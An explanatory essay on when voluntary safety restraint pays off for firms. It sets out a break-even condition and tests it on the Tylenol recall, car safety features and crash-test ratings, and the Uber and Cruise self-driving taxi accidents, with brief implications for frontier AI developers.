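# When Voluntary Safety Restraint Pays Off for Firms, and What That Predicts for AI Developers

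## What safety restraint is and how its payoff is measured

Safety restraint is a firm's choice to forgo a sale, feature, release or saving to lower a risk to others, beyond what the law requires. For example, a carmaker might fit protection that no rule demands, or a company that makes DNA to order might turn away a customer it cannot identify. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, might hold a model back for more testing or publish limits on what they will release. Restraint costs money, which the firm sometimes recovers because customers trust it more, officials give it access, or it avoids an accident, but sometimes the firm recovers nothing.

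The payoff is what restraint earns or saves the firm, compared with what would have happened without it. Measuring it is difficult mostly because no one can observe how the same firm would have done without restraint.

### Three kinds of restraint

Restraint is unilateral when a firm holds back on its own, whatever its rivals do. In industry self-regulation, firms agree on restraint among themselves, usually through a trade association's code. A firm may also choose restraint under government pressure, when no law requires it but officials have told the firm that refusing would probably lead to a statute, a denied licence or a lost contract.

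People often confuse unilateral restraint, industry codes and restraint under government pressure, and so miscalculate the payoff, because each has a different baseline. For unilateral restraint, the baseline is business as usual. For an industry code, the baseline is free riding, in which a firm benefits from other firms' restraint without paying for its own. Under government pressure, business as usual is not an option, so the baseline is the regulation the firm would otherwise face. A firm that gives up $10 million to avoid a rule that would have cost it $30 million is $20 million better off, though its accounts show only the $10 million loss.

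Few real cases fit a single type of restraint. Carmakers that sell safety as a feature and self-driving taxi companies that expand slowly come closest to unilateral restraint, although the taxi companies need permits and must always consider their regulators. Chemical firms adopted their industry's safety code, Responsible Care, together through their trade associations after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, when they faced the prospect of tighter law. Gene-synthesis companies screen their orders under a protocol that a group of them agreed on, alongside government guidance. Cryptography exports in the 1990s are the least voluntary case. United States law required a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and software firms weakened their foreign versions to get one, so they were choosing how to comply with a rule. Frontier AI developers provide examples of every kind, since they have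 delayed products alone, signed joint commitments and made promises at governments' invitation.

### The break-even condition

Restraint pays the firm when

T + A + R + (Δp × L) > C + D

where

- T is the gain from buyers' trust, meaning extra sales or higher prices from people who value the care;
- A is the gain from market access, which is permission or ability to sell to a group of buyers, granted by a licensing body, a large customer or a funder;
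- R is the gain from regulatory favour, which is lighter, faster or more trusting treatment by government in return for voluntary care;
- Δp is the fall in the chance of a disaster;
- L is the firm's loss if the disaster happens;
- C is the direct cost of the restraint;
- D is the cost of delay: revenue, customers and technical position lost by releasing later than planned.

R also includes two less friendly gains. One is pre-emption by self-regulation, where a firm restrains itself just enough that lawmakers or campaigners do not press for a stricter rule. The other is raising rivals' costs, where a firm gains from a rule that burdens its competitors more than it burdens the firm.

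A hypothetical software company is considering delaying a product by six months to test it further. It expects to gain $10 million from buyers' trust, $30 million from a hospital chain that will buy only tested software, and $5 million from quicker dealings with regulators. The testing should also cut the chance of a disaster that would cost $2 billion from 4 percent to 2 percent, which reduces the expected loss (Δp × L) by $40 million. The benefits total $85 million. The testing costs $15 million and the delay costs $60 million, so the company gains $10 million overall. Without the hospital chain, it loses $20 million. If the testing cuts the risk by only one percentage point instead of two, it loses $10 million, and no company can measure a difference that small in the chance of a disaster it has never had.

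L includes only the firm's own losses. Suppose the same disaster would also do $20 billion of harm to strangers, for which the firm would never pay. Even the one-point cut would then be worth $200 million to them, but the firm would still have a reason to skip it. Restraint can therefore be well worth having and still fail the condition, which tests only the firm's incentive.

Any of the gains can be negative, as when buyers dislike the safer product. T should include only what trust earns when there is no accident, because customers who stay after an accident already reduce L. If restraint reduces the size of the loss as well as its likelihood, the exact term is the expected loss before restraint minus the expected loss after it, p₀L₀ − p₁L₁. Firms have a shared reputation when public trust attaches to the whole industry, so that one firm's accident harms the others. This weakens the case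 for acting alone, because a careful firm can suffer a large part of L through a rival's accident, which its own care does little to prevent.

### Why success stories mislead

Famous recalls are a biased sample that favors the ones that worked, because writers collect cases from firms that are still around and proud of what they did. Anyone who has taken a management course has probably heard how Johnson & Johnson recalled its painkiller Tylenol after a poisoning and won its customers back. Far fewer people have heard of Encaprin, a brand of aspirin capsule that Procter & Gamble recalled in 1986 after an anonymous caller claimed to have put cyanide in it. The company found no tampering and resumed sales within about ten days, but sales never recovered and it retired the brand that August.

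Even a fair sample would leave a selection effect, the error of crediting restraint with results that come from the kind of firm that chooses it. Firms that can afford to hold back tend to be rich, well run and already trusted, and such firms usually do better than others anyway. Tylenol was the market leader, whereas Encaprin was barely two years old and struggling against newer painkillers when the call came.

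Researchers have three main ways to deal with the missing comparison. The first is an event study, which uses share prices. The researcher estimates how a firm's shares normally move with the market, then subtracts that normal movement from the actual movement on the days around a piece of news. The difference is the abnormal return. For example, if a share usually moves one for one with the market but falls 5 percent when the market rises 2 percent, its abnormal return is −7 percent. *Steps for Conducting an Event Study* defines the cumulative abnormal return as the sum of the abnormal returns over the chosen days, CAR = Σ AR. For a group of firms, researchers divide the average CAR by its standard deviation to see whether it stands out from ordinary noise.

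Because an event study covers a short window, it excludes slow trends in the business. It can also detect differences between similar events. Maloney (1999) reports in his lecture notes *Brand Names* that an airline's shares fall about 2 percent against the market when one of its planes crashes. He and the economist Mark Mitchell found a bigger fall when the airline was arguably at fault and little or none when it was not. Insurance rates followed the same pattern. But a share price reflects what investors believe at the time, and they can be wrong. Kalra, Henderson and Raines found in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* that shares in other chemical producers fell after the disaster and then recovered the whole loss.

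A matched comparison pairs each restrained firm with an unrestrained one of similar size, age and market. A before-and-after comparison also tracks how the firms change over time. If a firm's sales rise 12 percent after it adopts a safety policy while similar firms' sales rise 9 percent, the policy accounts for at most three percentage points of the growth. Both methods adjust only for differences that a researcher can measure, so they can't correct for one such as good management, which may produce both the policy and the sales.

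An instrumental variable can isolate the effect of restraint on profits. It is something that pushes some firms towards restraint and affects their profits in no other way. Suppose a state offers free safety advisers to chemical plants chosen by lottery. Of the chosen plants, 60 percent adopt a stricter practice, against 20 percent of the rest, and the chosen plants earn $2 million more on average. Because the lottery was random, the two groups were alike on average to begin with. If the advisers affected profits only by getting plants to adopt the practice, the $2 million comes from the extra 40 percent that adopted it, who must have gained an average of $5 million each. If the advisers also showed plants how to waste less steam, the estimate is invalid, and the data alone will not reveal the problem.

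### The Tylenol recall

Between September 29 and October 1, 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra Strength Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. The company concluded that the tampering had happened in Chicago, not in manufacturing, because the capsules came from two different plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas. James Burke, the chairman of Johnson & Johnson, wanted to recall the capsules everywhere. According to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against it. The FBI thought a recall would show the poisoner that he could cripple a big company, and the FDA feared it would cause more anxiety than it relieved. After an apparent copycat poisoning with strychnine in California, the FDA changed its mind, and on October 5 the company recalled 31 million bottles.

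Tylenol had held 35 percent of the painkiller market. Any drug company can make acetaminophen, its only active ingredient, so that share depended on the brand name. According to Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983), the share fell to 7 percent after the deaths and was nearly 29 percent a year later, a little over 80 percent of the old level. It later passed the old level, as a federal judge noted when the company sued its insurers over the recall (Barry (1986), in *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co*). Barry put the recall's cost at about $100 million, from estimates that had ranged from $40 million to $150 million, and Time gives $50 million after tax. Johnson & Johnson bore the whole cost because it had no recall insurance, having found the premium prohibitive, and it lost the suit.

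Tylenol brought in 17 percent of Johnson & Johnson's net income in 1981, according to Fortune's *The day poisoned Tylenol killed three people* (2024).

Johnson & Johnson's shares stood at 46⅛ the night before news of the Tylenol poisonings. They dropped seven points, about 15 percent, within days and then settled in the low 40s. Event studies give a larger loss. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992) puts the decline at about 29 percent of the company's market value, or $2.31 billion, while Econlib's *Brand Names* gives $2 billion and "more than 20 percent". Much of the gap is probably due to the market's steep rise that October, since event studies measure a share's return relative to the market. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found losses far above the direct costs and above any losses at other pain-reliever makers.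 The exact size depends on the method. *Use of Event Studies to Estimate Brand Value* (2002), a Virginia Tech thesis, presents alternative estimates of the damage to the brand as more accurate than Mitchell's.

These figures are evidence about the poisonings, and they estimate L in the break-even condition. They can't isolate the effect of the recall, which happened within the same few days as the California case and the first surveys of frightened customers. If anything, investors usually take a recall as bad news. Maloney describes work by the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman, who found that share prices fell by much more than the out-of-pocket cost when car and drug makers announced recalls.

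The 1992 study also has a finding that bears on R. Shares in 28 other drug companies held up when the poisonings happened but fell later, by an average of $310 million per firm, around the hearings on the packaging rules that followed. These losses alone don't show that Johnson & Johnson gained by raising rivals' costs. It had its triple-sealed package in shops within about ten weeks, but the rules bound it too, and showing a gain would require a rise in its own shares on the same days.

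The recovery in market share is also hard to attribute to any one cause. Besides recalling the capsules, the company gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each, sent its sales force on a million visits to doctors and pharmacists, ran testimonial advertisements and put its chairman on television. Maloney credits the advertising campaign with restoring the brand's lead and estimates that it cost roughly as much over the year as the stock-market loss. That estimate is hard to believe for a brand whose makers had expected half a billion dollars of sales in 1983, but the spending was clearly heavy. The company was also lucky that most users didn't blame it. Moore reports that in the company's first surveys, 87 percent of Tylenol users said they did not hold the maker responsible, although 61 percent still did not expect to buy the capsules again.

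A wave of tampering in 1986 led to several other recalls, but they don't allow a matched comparison between firms that recalled and firms that refused, because no maker in the set found poison and left its capsules on sale. Citeline's *Bristol-Myers Discontinuing OTC Capsule Business* attributes this to a "lack of options" once tampering comes to light. SmithKline pulled three capsule medicines that March. It brought back Contac and Teldrin but dropped Dietac, whose sales had already been declining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contac Coming Back in Caplets*. Encaprin was recalled and did not return, and Bristol-Myers recalled its Excedrin capsules and left the capsule business. The strong brands came back and the weak ones mostly did not, as one would expect if a brand's health before the recall mattered more than the recall itself.

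With T, A and R set to zero, the break-even condition still allows a rough check of whether the avoided accident alone could cover the cost of the recall. The recall cost $50 million after tax, and the first poisonings cost shareholders about $2 billion. If a second wave would have cost as much, the recall would have paid for itself by cutting the chance of one by 2.5 percentage points. A second wave might well have cost less, since the brand had already lost much of its value. When poisoned Tylenol killed again in 1986, the company's shares lost $5.50 in a week, or about a tenth of their value, by the figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*. Halving L raises the threshold to 5 points. Sales lost while the capsules were off the shelves raise it further, but not by much, because sales of Tylenol products had initially fallen 80 percent anyway.

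Burke extended the recall from the Chicago area to the whole country against the agencies' advice. For that extension, Δp depended on how many copycats would have struck and how far the original poisoner had travelled, and nobody knew either in the first week of October. During the recall, Barry notes, searchers found three more potentially lethal doses of cyanide in Tylenol bottles (two, according to the company's own complaint). All of them were in the Chicago area, where the company had already begun recalling capsules, so they don't show that the extension cleared the five-point threshold.

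In Barry's view, Johnson & Johnson might have faced criminal liability if more people had died after it knew of the link to its capsules, and ignoring the poisonings would have been wilful misconduct. The local recall was therefore close to a legal duty, and only the national recall was restraint in the full sense. Burke testified that the motives were both moral and commercial. The company's lawyers told the court that the moral reason would have been enough by itself. If true, this means that the company would have recalled the capsules whether or not it expected to benefit financially.

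## Car safety ratings: selling safety that buyers can check

Unlike Johnson & Johnson, which recalled Tylenol in the middle of a disaster, carmakers have tried to earn buyers' trust in ordinary times by selling safety as a feature. Their experience since the 1950s is a good test of the trust term (T) in the break-even condition. The accident term matters much less to them because the driver's insurer usually pays when an ordinary car crashes, whereas a self-driving taxi company is its own driver.

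A carmaker that spends an extra $100 a car on a stronger door frame gets the money back only if buyers find out about the frame, believe that it works, and care enough to pay more or switch from another brand. Convincing buyers that it works is the hardest part. They can feel how a car accelerates on a test drive, but they can't test how it protects them in a crash, and most owners never have a serious one. A rival with a weak frame can also run the same advertisement. If buyers can't tell the two cars apart, they have no reason to pay more for the better one, and the careful maker is $100 worse off on every car it sells.

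Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation, explains that by the mid-1950s dozens of firms had rushed into the seat belt business and shoppers could not judge a belt by looking at it. In 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing group, bought 39 brands and tested them in a laboratory. Two-thirds failed, some with broken buckles or torn stitching. The failures included belts on the options lists for Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

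### Ford's 1956 safety package

In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 cars with safety features it called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way slowly under the driver's chest, and a mirror with plastic backing to hold broken glass. Seat belts and crash padding were optional, at $25 for both or $16 for the padding alone. No law required any of these features, and Ford estimated that together they could cut crash injuries by 35 to 50 percent.

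Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division and later became US Secretary of Defense, pushed the plan through despite colleagues who thought any mention of accidents would scare buyers off. He also argued that the government would soon step in if carmakers did nothing, which is an argument about regulatory favour (R). Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it, about $7 million, for safety.

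Chevrolet, Ford's main rival and a General Motors (GM) brand, advertised speed and took an early lead in sales. In January 1956 Ford's management ordered its publicists to play safety down, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

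The sales figures don't show that safety hurt Ford. Its factory sales fell 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6 percent. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. Ford's managers had expected a disaster because Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own. Some of them credited the safety campaign with about 200,000 more sales than they had forecast. If they were right, the safety advertising cost only about $36 per extra car. But the people who supplied the sales estimate had also run the campaign, and sales could have beaten a pessimistic forecast without it. Ford's share rose further in 1957, to 30.4 percent, after it had introduced a new body and gone back to advertising style and performance.

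Orders for the optional parts are more direct evidence of demand. According to Ford, 45 percent of buyers ordered the padding, whereas only 25 percent had ordered its automatic transmission in that option's first year. This comparison favors the padding because it cost only $16. Fewer buyers ordered belts. Ford said one in seven did, and Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2 percent. Even so, McNamara told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from makers who were used to supplying 50 a month.

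Ronan thinks safety sold well. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* calls Ford's Lifeguard package "a miserable failure". Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* argues that Ford neither gained nor lost against Chevrolet and that buyers mostly ignored the campaign. That account fits the market shares best. T was probably positive but small, and it didn't last, because GM had begun offering belts as an option by late 1955.

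GM may also have helped to end the campaign. Ronan repeats an account by Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, that a GM executive called Ford's vice-president of sales in December 1955 to object. GM feared that talk of crashes would hurt the whole industry's reputation, spoiling people's pleasure in driving and reducing every carmaker's sales. If Nader is right, Ford's retreat is weaker evidence about what buyers wanted than the industry assumed.

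### General Motors' airbags

GM made a bigger bet on safety in the 1970s. It fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolet Impalas as a trial, then offered them to the public on large Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs for the 1974 to 1976 model years. According to Invention & Technology, GM installed tooling for 100,000 airbag cars a year. It built 10,321 in three years, about 3 percent of capacity. The option cost from $181 on a 1974 Buick to $300 on a 1976 Cadillac.

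GM invested in airbags partly to prepare for regulation. In 1969 the government warned carmakers that it would require automatic protection, initially by 1972, but the rule was repeatedly delayed and the fight over it lasted until 1984. GM's president, Edward Cole, wanted airbags anyway.

Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983) examined GM's failure to sell airbags, using the company's documents and interviews with dealers and buyers. The study, done for the government, concluded that a seller has to calm buyers' fears and doubts first, because otherwise they can dismiss airbags as poor value. The Wall Street Journal had accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales. Invention & Technology describes this accusation as bizarre given what GM had spent, but dealers had not paid for the tooling and might well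 have preferred to sell other options, such as vinyl roofs.

Seeing airbags work changed buyers' minds. In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons, both with a driver's airbag, hit each other on a blind hilltop in Virginia at a closing speed of 70 miles per hour. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries and later appeared together in a safety film. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, estimated that buyers became willing to pay more for airbags as news of real experiences spread through the media and friends. They concluded that carmakers offered airbags because buyers wanted them, and that the market had worked.

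That conclusion slightly overstates the market's role. The government's final rule phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year. Carmakers could comply with automatic belts instead of airbags, but the rule gave all of them a reason to install some form of automatic protection. Buyers could learn from other people's airbags only because enough cars had them, and the rule probably contributed to that. GM had sold too few cars with airbags in the 1970s for word to spread.

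### How a crash test becomes a rating

An independent test can convince buyers that a car is safe much faster. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, set up its New Car Assessment Program in 1978 and crashed the first cars the following year. By the early 1990s, according to NHTSA, it was driving about 37 new models a year into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. The program was meant to inform the public, not to set a standard, so no car could fail. In 1991 Congress told the agency to make the results better known, and the five-star scale followed.

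Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, describe how the ratings work. For a frontal crash before 2011, NHTSA used two readings from a crash dummy, one for the head and one for the chest. It converted each into a probability of serious injury and then combined them:

P = 1 − (1 − P_head) × (1 − P_chest)

If a car had a 6 percent chance of serious head injury and a 9 percent chance of serious chest injury, the combined chance was 14.5 percent. That earned four stars, which covered 11 to 20 percent, while five stars required 10 percent or less. In 2011 NHTSA added more injury measures, a smaller dummy and a side crash into a pole, and made the thresholds stricter.

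The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that insurers fund, has published its own ratings since 1995. In the side test that Liu and colleagues describe, a 1,500-kilogram barrier hit a parked car at 50 kilometres per hour. Engineers graded how close the pillar between the doors came to the driver's seat, along with the injuries to the dummy's head, neck, torso and pelvis. Each body region got the grade of its worst measurement. A demerit system then combined the five grades into one rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Cars that do well enough across all the tests win a Top Safety Pick award, and the IIHS changes the requirements most years.

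Euro NCAP, the European program, began in 1997 with backing from seven governments, the European Commission, and motoring and consumer groups, according to the IIHS. Carmakers attacked its first results that February, arguing that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four stars that July. The Rover 100, a small British car whose body dated from 1980, got one star. Its sales collapsed and Rover soon stopped making it, although such an old design was near the end of its production anyway.

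American designs changed quickly too. Sheehan-Connor's conference abstract *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) notes that far more models than usual had major redesigns in 1995, when the IIHS's tests started. Carmakers had known the tests were coming. Newer designs began scoring better than older ones only after 1995. In 2012 the IIHS added a frontal test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. The average car scored about "marginal". Carmakers restructured 97 models for the US market, and by 2016 three-quarters scored "good".

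Carmakers had mostly strengthened the side that the IIHS tested. When the IIHS began testing the passenger's side in 2017, cars averaged 2.3 on a four-point scale there, compared with 3.4 on the driver's side. Liu and colleagues also found that by 2015 many side-test measurements clustered just inside the limit for the best grade. Carmakers profit from safety that a rating can show and have little reason to go further.

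Ratings also lose their effect as more cars score well. By the mid-2000s so many cars earned four or five stars that buyers could see few differences between new models and carmakers had little incentive to improve, according to *Vehicle Safety*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Transparency Policy Project reports that critics also thought the stars made cars seem safer than they were, since a one-star car could have a 40 percent chance of rolling over.

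The remedy is to keep making the tests harder. To win the IIHS's highest award for 2025, Top Safety Pick+, a car needed a good result in a frontal test with a second dummy in the back seat. Since 2026 Euro NCAP has scored cars on four stages (safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash), and it rewards physical controls for basics such as indicators and wipers. NHTSA decided in 2024 to add four driver-assistance technologies, including automatic braking for pedestrians, from the 2026 model year, but in 2025 it delayed the start by a year.

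### How much buyers respond

The best estimate of what a good rating is worth comes from *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025). To address the selection problem, Duong and Scott used yearly changes in the Top Safety Pick award's requirements to separate the effect of the award from the effect of being a good car. For example, one of the eight tests didn't count towards the award in 2018, but in 2019 a car needed at least an "acceptable" grade in it. A car with a "marginal" grade in that test could win in 2018 and miss out in 2019 with identical results.

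Using new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, and holding each car's grades constant, they found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11 percent, which would increase the average model's market share from 0.6 to about 0.66 percent. As a check, they tested whether outdated requirements also predicted sales and found no significant effect.

This estimate is large enough to pay for real engineering. Take a model that sells 100,000 cars a year at a profit of $2,000 each. With an 11 percent gain it sells 111,000, and the maker breaks even if the extra safety costs $198 a car. In general, the most it can spend per car is

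m × g / (1 + g)

where m is the profit per car and g is the proportional gain in sales. The maker also has to pay for the redesign. Liu and colleagues found that models newly earned an award in about 14 percent of the years when their makers redesigned them and in about 3 percent of other years, so much of the cost probably comes as a lump sum.

The 11 percent gain is less attractive than it looks, for two reasons. Dealers and manufacturers advertise the award, so some of the gain comes from paid marketing. Most of the gain must also be sales taken from other cars, since few people buy an extra car because one has won an award. If every competing model wins it, nobody gains much, but a maker without the award would then lose sales. Each firm therefore still has a reason to keep up, though later awards are closer to a requirement for staying in the market than a reward for being careful.

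Other studies also found that safety ratings affect demand, but they are less precise about the size of the effect. Liu and colleagues studied monthly US sales of 1,727 combinations of model and model year from 2013 to 2017, and found that the award increased demand but that buyers ignored the more detailed grades. *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* (Sheehan-Connor, 2022) found that buyers bought more of the highly rated cars after IIHS testing began.

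One study, *Crash Test Dummies?* (Pruitt and Hoffer, 2004), found that broadcasts of IIHS crash tests on NBC's Dateline affected neither market shares nor share prices, even though the ratings closely tracked injury claims for similar cars. Pruitt and Hoffer suggest that the way the tests were presented may explain this. That is plausible, because their paper came out before the IIHS started giving awards, and a single badge on an advertisement is much easier to use than a film of a crash. This null result leaves better evidence for an effect on sales than for an effect on company value.

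Buyers seem to reward good results more than they punish bad ones. In May 2013 the IIHS gave the Subaru Forester a top award and rated the Jeep Patriot "poor" in the same set of tests. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) describes an IIHS survey of 275 dealers of each brand. Dealers reported that Forester sales rose 14 percent and sales of all Subarus rose 11 percent, while Patriot sales fell only 2 percent (IIHS, *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*). The institute's president said "Safety sells", but he has an interest in people believing his tests matter, and sales over a few weeks are noisy.

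Safer cars also attract safer drivers, which makes the cars look safer than they are. Liu and colleagues estimate that driving habits alone make drivers of award-winning cars about 22 percent less likely to die. Among 2012 to 2018 models, award winners had 7.88 driver deaths per million cars each quarter and the rest had 9.95, so careful drivers may account for much of this 21 percent gap. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They think drivers used the extra protection to go faster. Sheehan-Connor disagrees about the overall result, and estimates that the IIHS's tests prevent 1,650 deaths a year and are worth at least $3,000 a vehicle.

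In nearly all of these studies, the person who pays for the safety is also the person it protects. Buyers are much less willing to pay for the safety of strangers, as their preference for heavy cars shows. Earlier research cited by Duong and Scott found that an extra 1,000 pounds in one car raises the risk of death in the other by up to 47 percent. Neither US program counts the advantage of weight in its frontal crash ratings, and Duong and Scott think this is better. They estimate that if the ratings counted it, buyers would respond to every 100-pound rise in the average car's weight by choosing a car 7 pounds heavier, and the immediate cost of the resulting deaths would be up to $215 million. The difference between protecting customers and protecting strangers matters for AI models too, since their worst accidents could harm people who never bought one.

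### Did Volvo profit from safety?

Volvo is the usual example of a firm that profited from being careful. In 1959 it began fitting the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, which holds the chest and hips with one continuous strap. It let other carmakers use the patent for free, and nearly every car now has one. Volvo gave up both royalties and exclusive use of the design, so any payoff from the belt had to come through the company's reputation.

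Volvo's later history doesn't suggest that its reputation for safety was very valuable. The Volvo group sold its car business to Ford in 1999 for $6.45 billion, and in 2010 Ford agreed to sell it to the Chinese carmaker Geely for $1.8 billion. Volvo's US sales fell from about 139,000 cars in 2004 to about 56,000 in 2014, although it was just as famous for safety at the end of that decade. Worldwide sales reached a record of about 763,000 in 2024, after Geely had paid for a new range of models. We can't know how Volvo would have done without its reputation. Saab, the other Swedish carmaker, also had a good reputation for safety, and it went bankrupt in 2011.

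Better evidence comes from August 2012, when the IIHS published the first results of its new frontal crash test. Only two of the 11 midsize luxury cars tested earned a "good" rating, and one of them, the Volvo S60, held up best structurally. The IIHS then telephoned Volvo's US dealers. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports that S60 sales were 41 percent higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and sales of all Volvos were 18 percent higher. However, figures from the 156 dealers who reported all four weeks show that the week before was a slow one.

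| Week in 2012 | S60 | Other Volvos | All Volvos |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 to August 4 | 317 | 729 | 1,046 |
| August 5 to 11 | 261 | 537 | 798 |
| August 12 to 18 (results on August 14) | 329 | 493 | 822 |
| August 19 to 25 | 369 | 575 | 944 |

Compared with the average of the two weeks before the announcement, S60 sales in the last week were up 28 percent, but total Volvo sales were up only 2 percent. Sales of the other models fell 9 percent. Some of the new S60 buyers would probably have bought a different Volvo otherwise, in which case Volvo gained much less than the 28 percent rise suggests, but four weeks of sales data are too few to be sure.

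The dealers' other answers are more encouraging for Volvo. Of the 206 who took part, 55 percent said more customers were now giving Volvo's safety as a reason to consider the brand. Volvo had marketed itself on safety for decades, but a single outside test still made more customers mention it. A carmaker that already invests in safety has a lot to gain from a test that shows it, which may be why Volvo Cars, in *Volvo Supports Enhanced NHTSA 5-Star Ratings* (2015), backed a plan to include crash-avoidance systems in the US star ratings.

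## Self-driving taxis: slow deployment and the cost of one accident

A self-driving taxi company has much more to lose from a crash than a carmaker that uses its crash-test ratings to sell cars. The taxi company is responsible for its software's mistakes, and in California it also needs state permits to operate, so one bad crash can stop its whole business.

### Restraint as insurance

A company that tests its cars for longer, or keeps them off difficult roads, is buying something like insurance. It pays now to make a disaster less likely. With the gains from trust, access and regulatory favour set to zero, as in the rough check on the Tylenol recall, the break-even condition reduces to

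Δp > (C + D) / L

Restraint costs the firm money every quarter and, unlike fire insurance, never pays out. When nothing goes wrong, managers can't tell whether they prevented a disaster or were never going to have one. A rival's accident gives them some evidence of how likely a disaster is and what it costs.

Firms with less to lose spend less on precautions. To pay for itself, a precaution that costs $5 million needs to cut the risk of a ruinous accident by only 0.05 percentage points if the firm has $10 billion at stake, but by 5 points if the firm is a start-up worth $100 million.

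### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the company's software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms. It had also recently cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which saved one salary per car.

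Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, and Uber didn't return to public roads until that December, in Pittsburgh. In December 2020 it transferred the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora.

The crash set Uber's program back but probably didn't end it, though people often say it did. It stopped testing for nine months and lost Uber a lot of goodwill. But in April 2019, a year after the crash, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment firm SoftBank put $1 billion into the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. By the time Uber gave the unit up, the pandemic had greatly reduced demand for its rides and the unit was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

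### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a self-driving company that GM controlled, is a clearer case. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the taxi's first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise's staff had not told officials about the dragging and had relied on the video to reveal it. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere. Its chief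 executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case over a false report. Losing its permit hurt the company far more, because it immediately ended Cruise's business in its main city and the company could not simply pay to get the permit back.

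Cruise's fall therefore isn't a pure test of slow deployment. Cruise might have kept some of its permits if it had described the dragging at the first meeting, although the DMV also objected to the car itself. Candour would have reduced the size of the loss, L, but not the chance of a crash, and it would have cost Cruise almost nothing.

### What the accident cost General Motors

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and had spent more than $10 billion on it by December 10, 2024, when it announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis. The loss from the crash, L, is the value of Cruise's future profits just before the crash minus their value afterwards. GM's past spending is a convenient first estimate of L, but it doesn't measure that change in value.

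The true figure could be lower, because GM might have given up even without the crash. It blamed the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping. The figure could also be higher. Investors had valued Cruise at $30 billion in 2021, and its internal share price fell by more than half in the months after the crash, which would mean a loss of about $15 billion if the 2021 valuation still held. I think $10 billion is right to within a factor of about two.

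Even with so much at stake, a general slowdown was hard to justify by accident risk alone. Cruise was losing about $2 billion a year. If waiting a year meant one more year of losses before the business could earn anything, the wait had to cut the chance of disaster by at least 20 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Specific precautions were much cheaper. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that the cars would stay still after certain collisions. If writing and testing that change earlier had cost $10 million, it would have needed to cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points to pay for itself.

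### Waymo's record

Waymo began in 2009 as a project at Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, still controls it. It didn't offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. Cruise entered new cities faster, but Waymo had driven more miles without a human driver by October 2023, about 7 million compared with about 5 million for Cruise. Waymo's restraint was mostly in the years of testing before it opened to the public.

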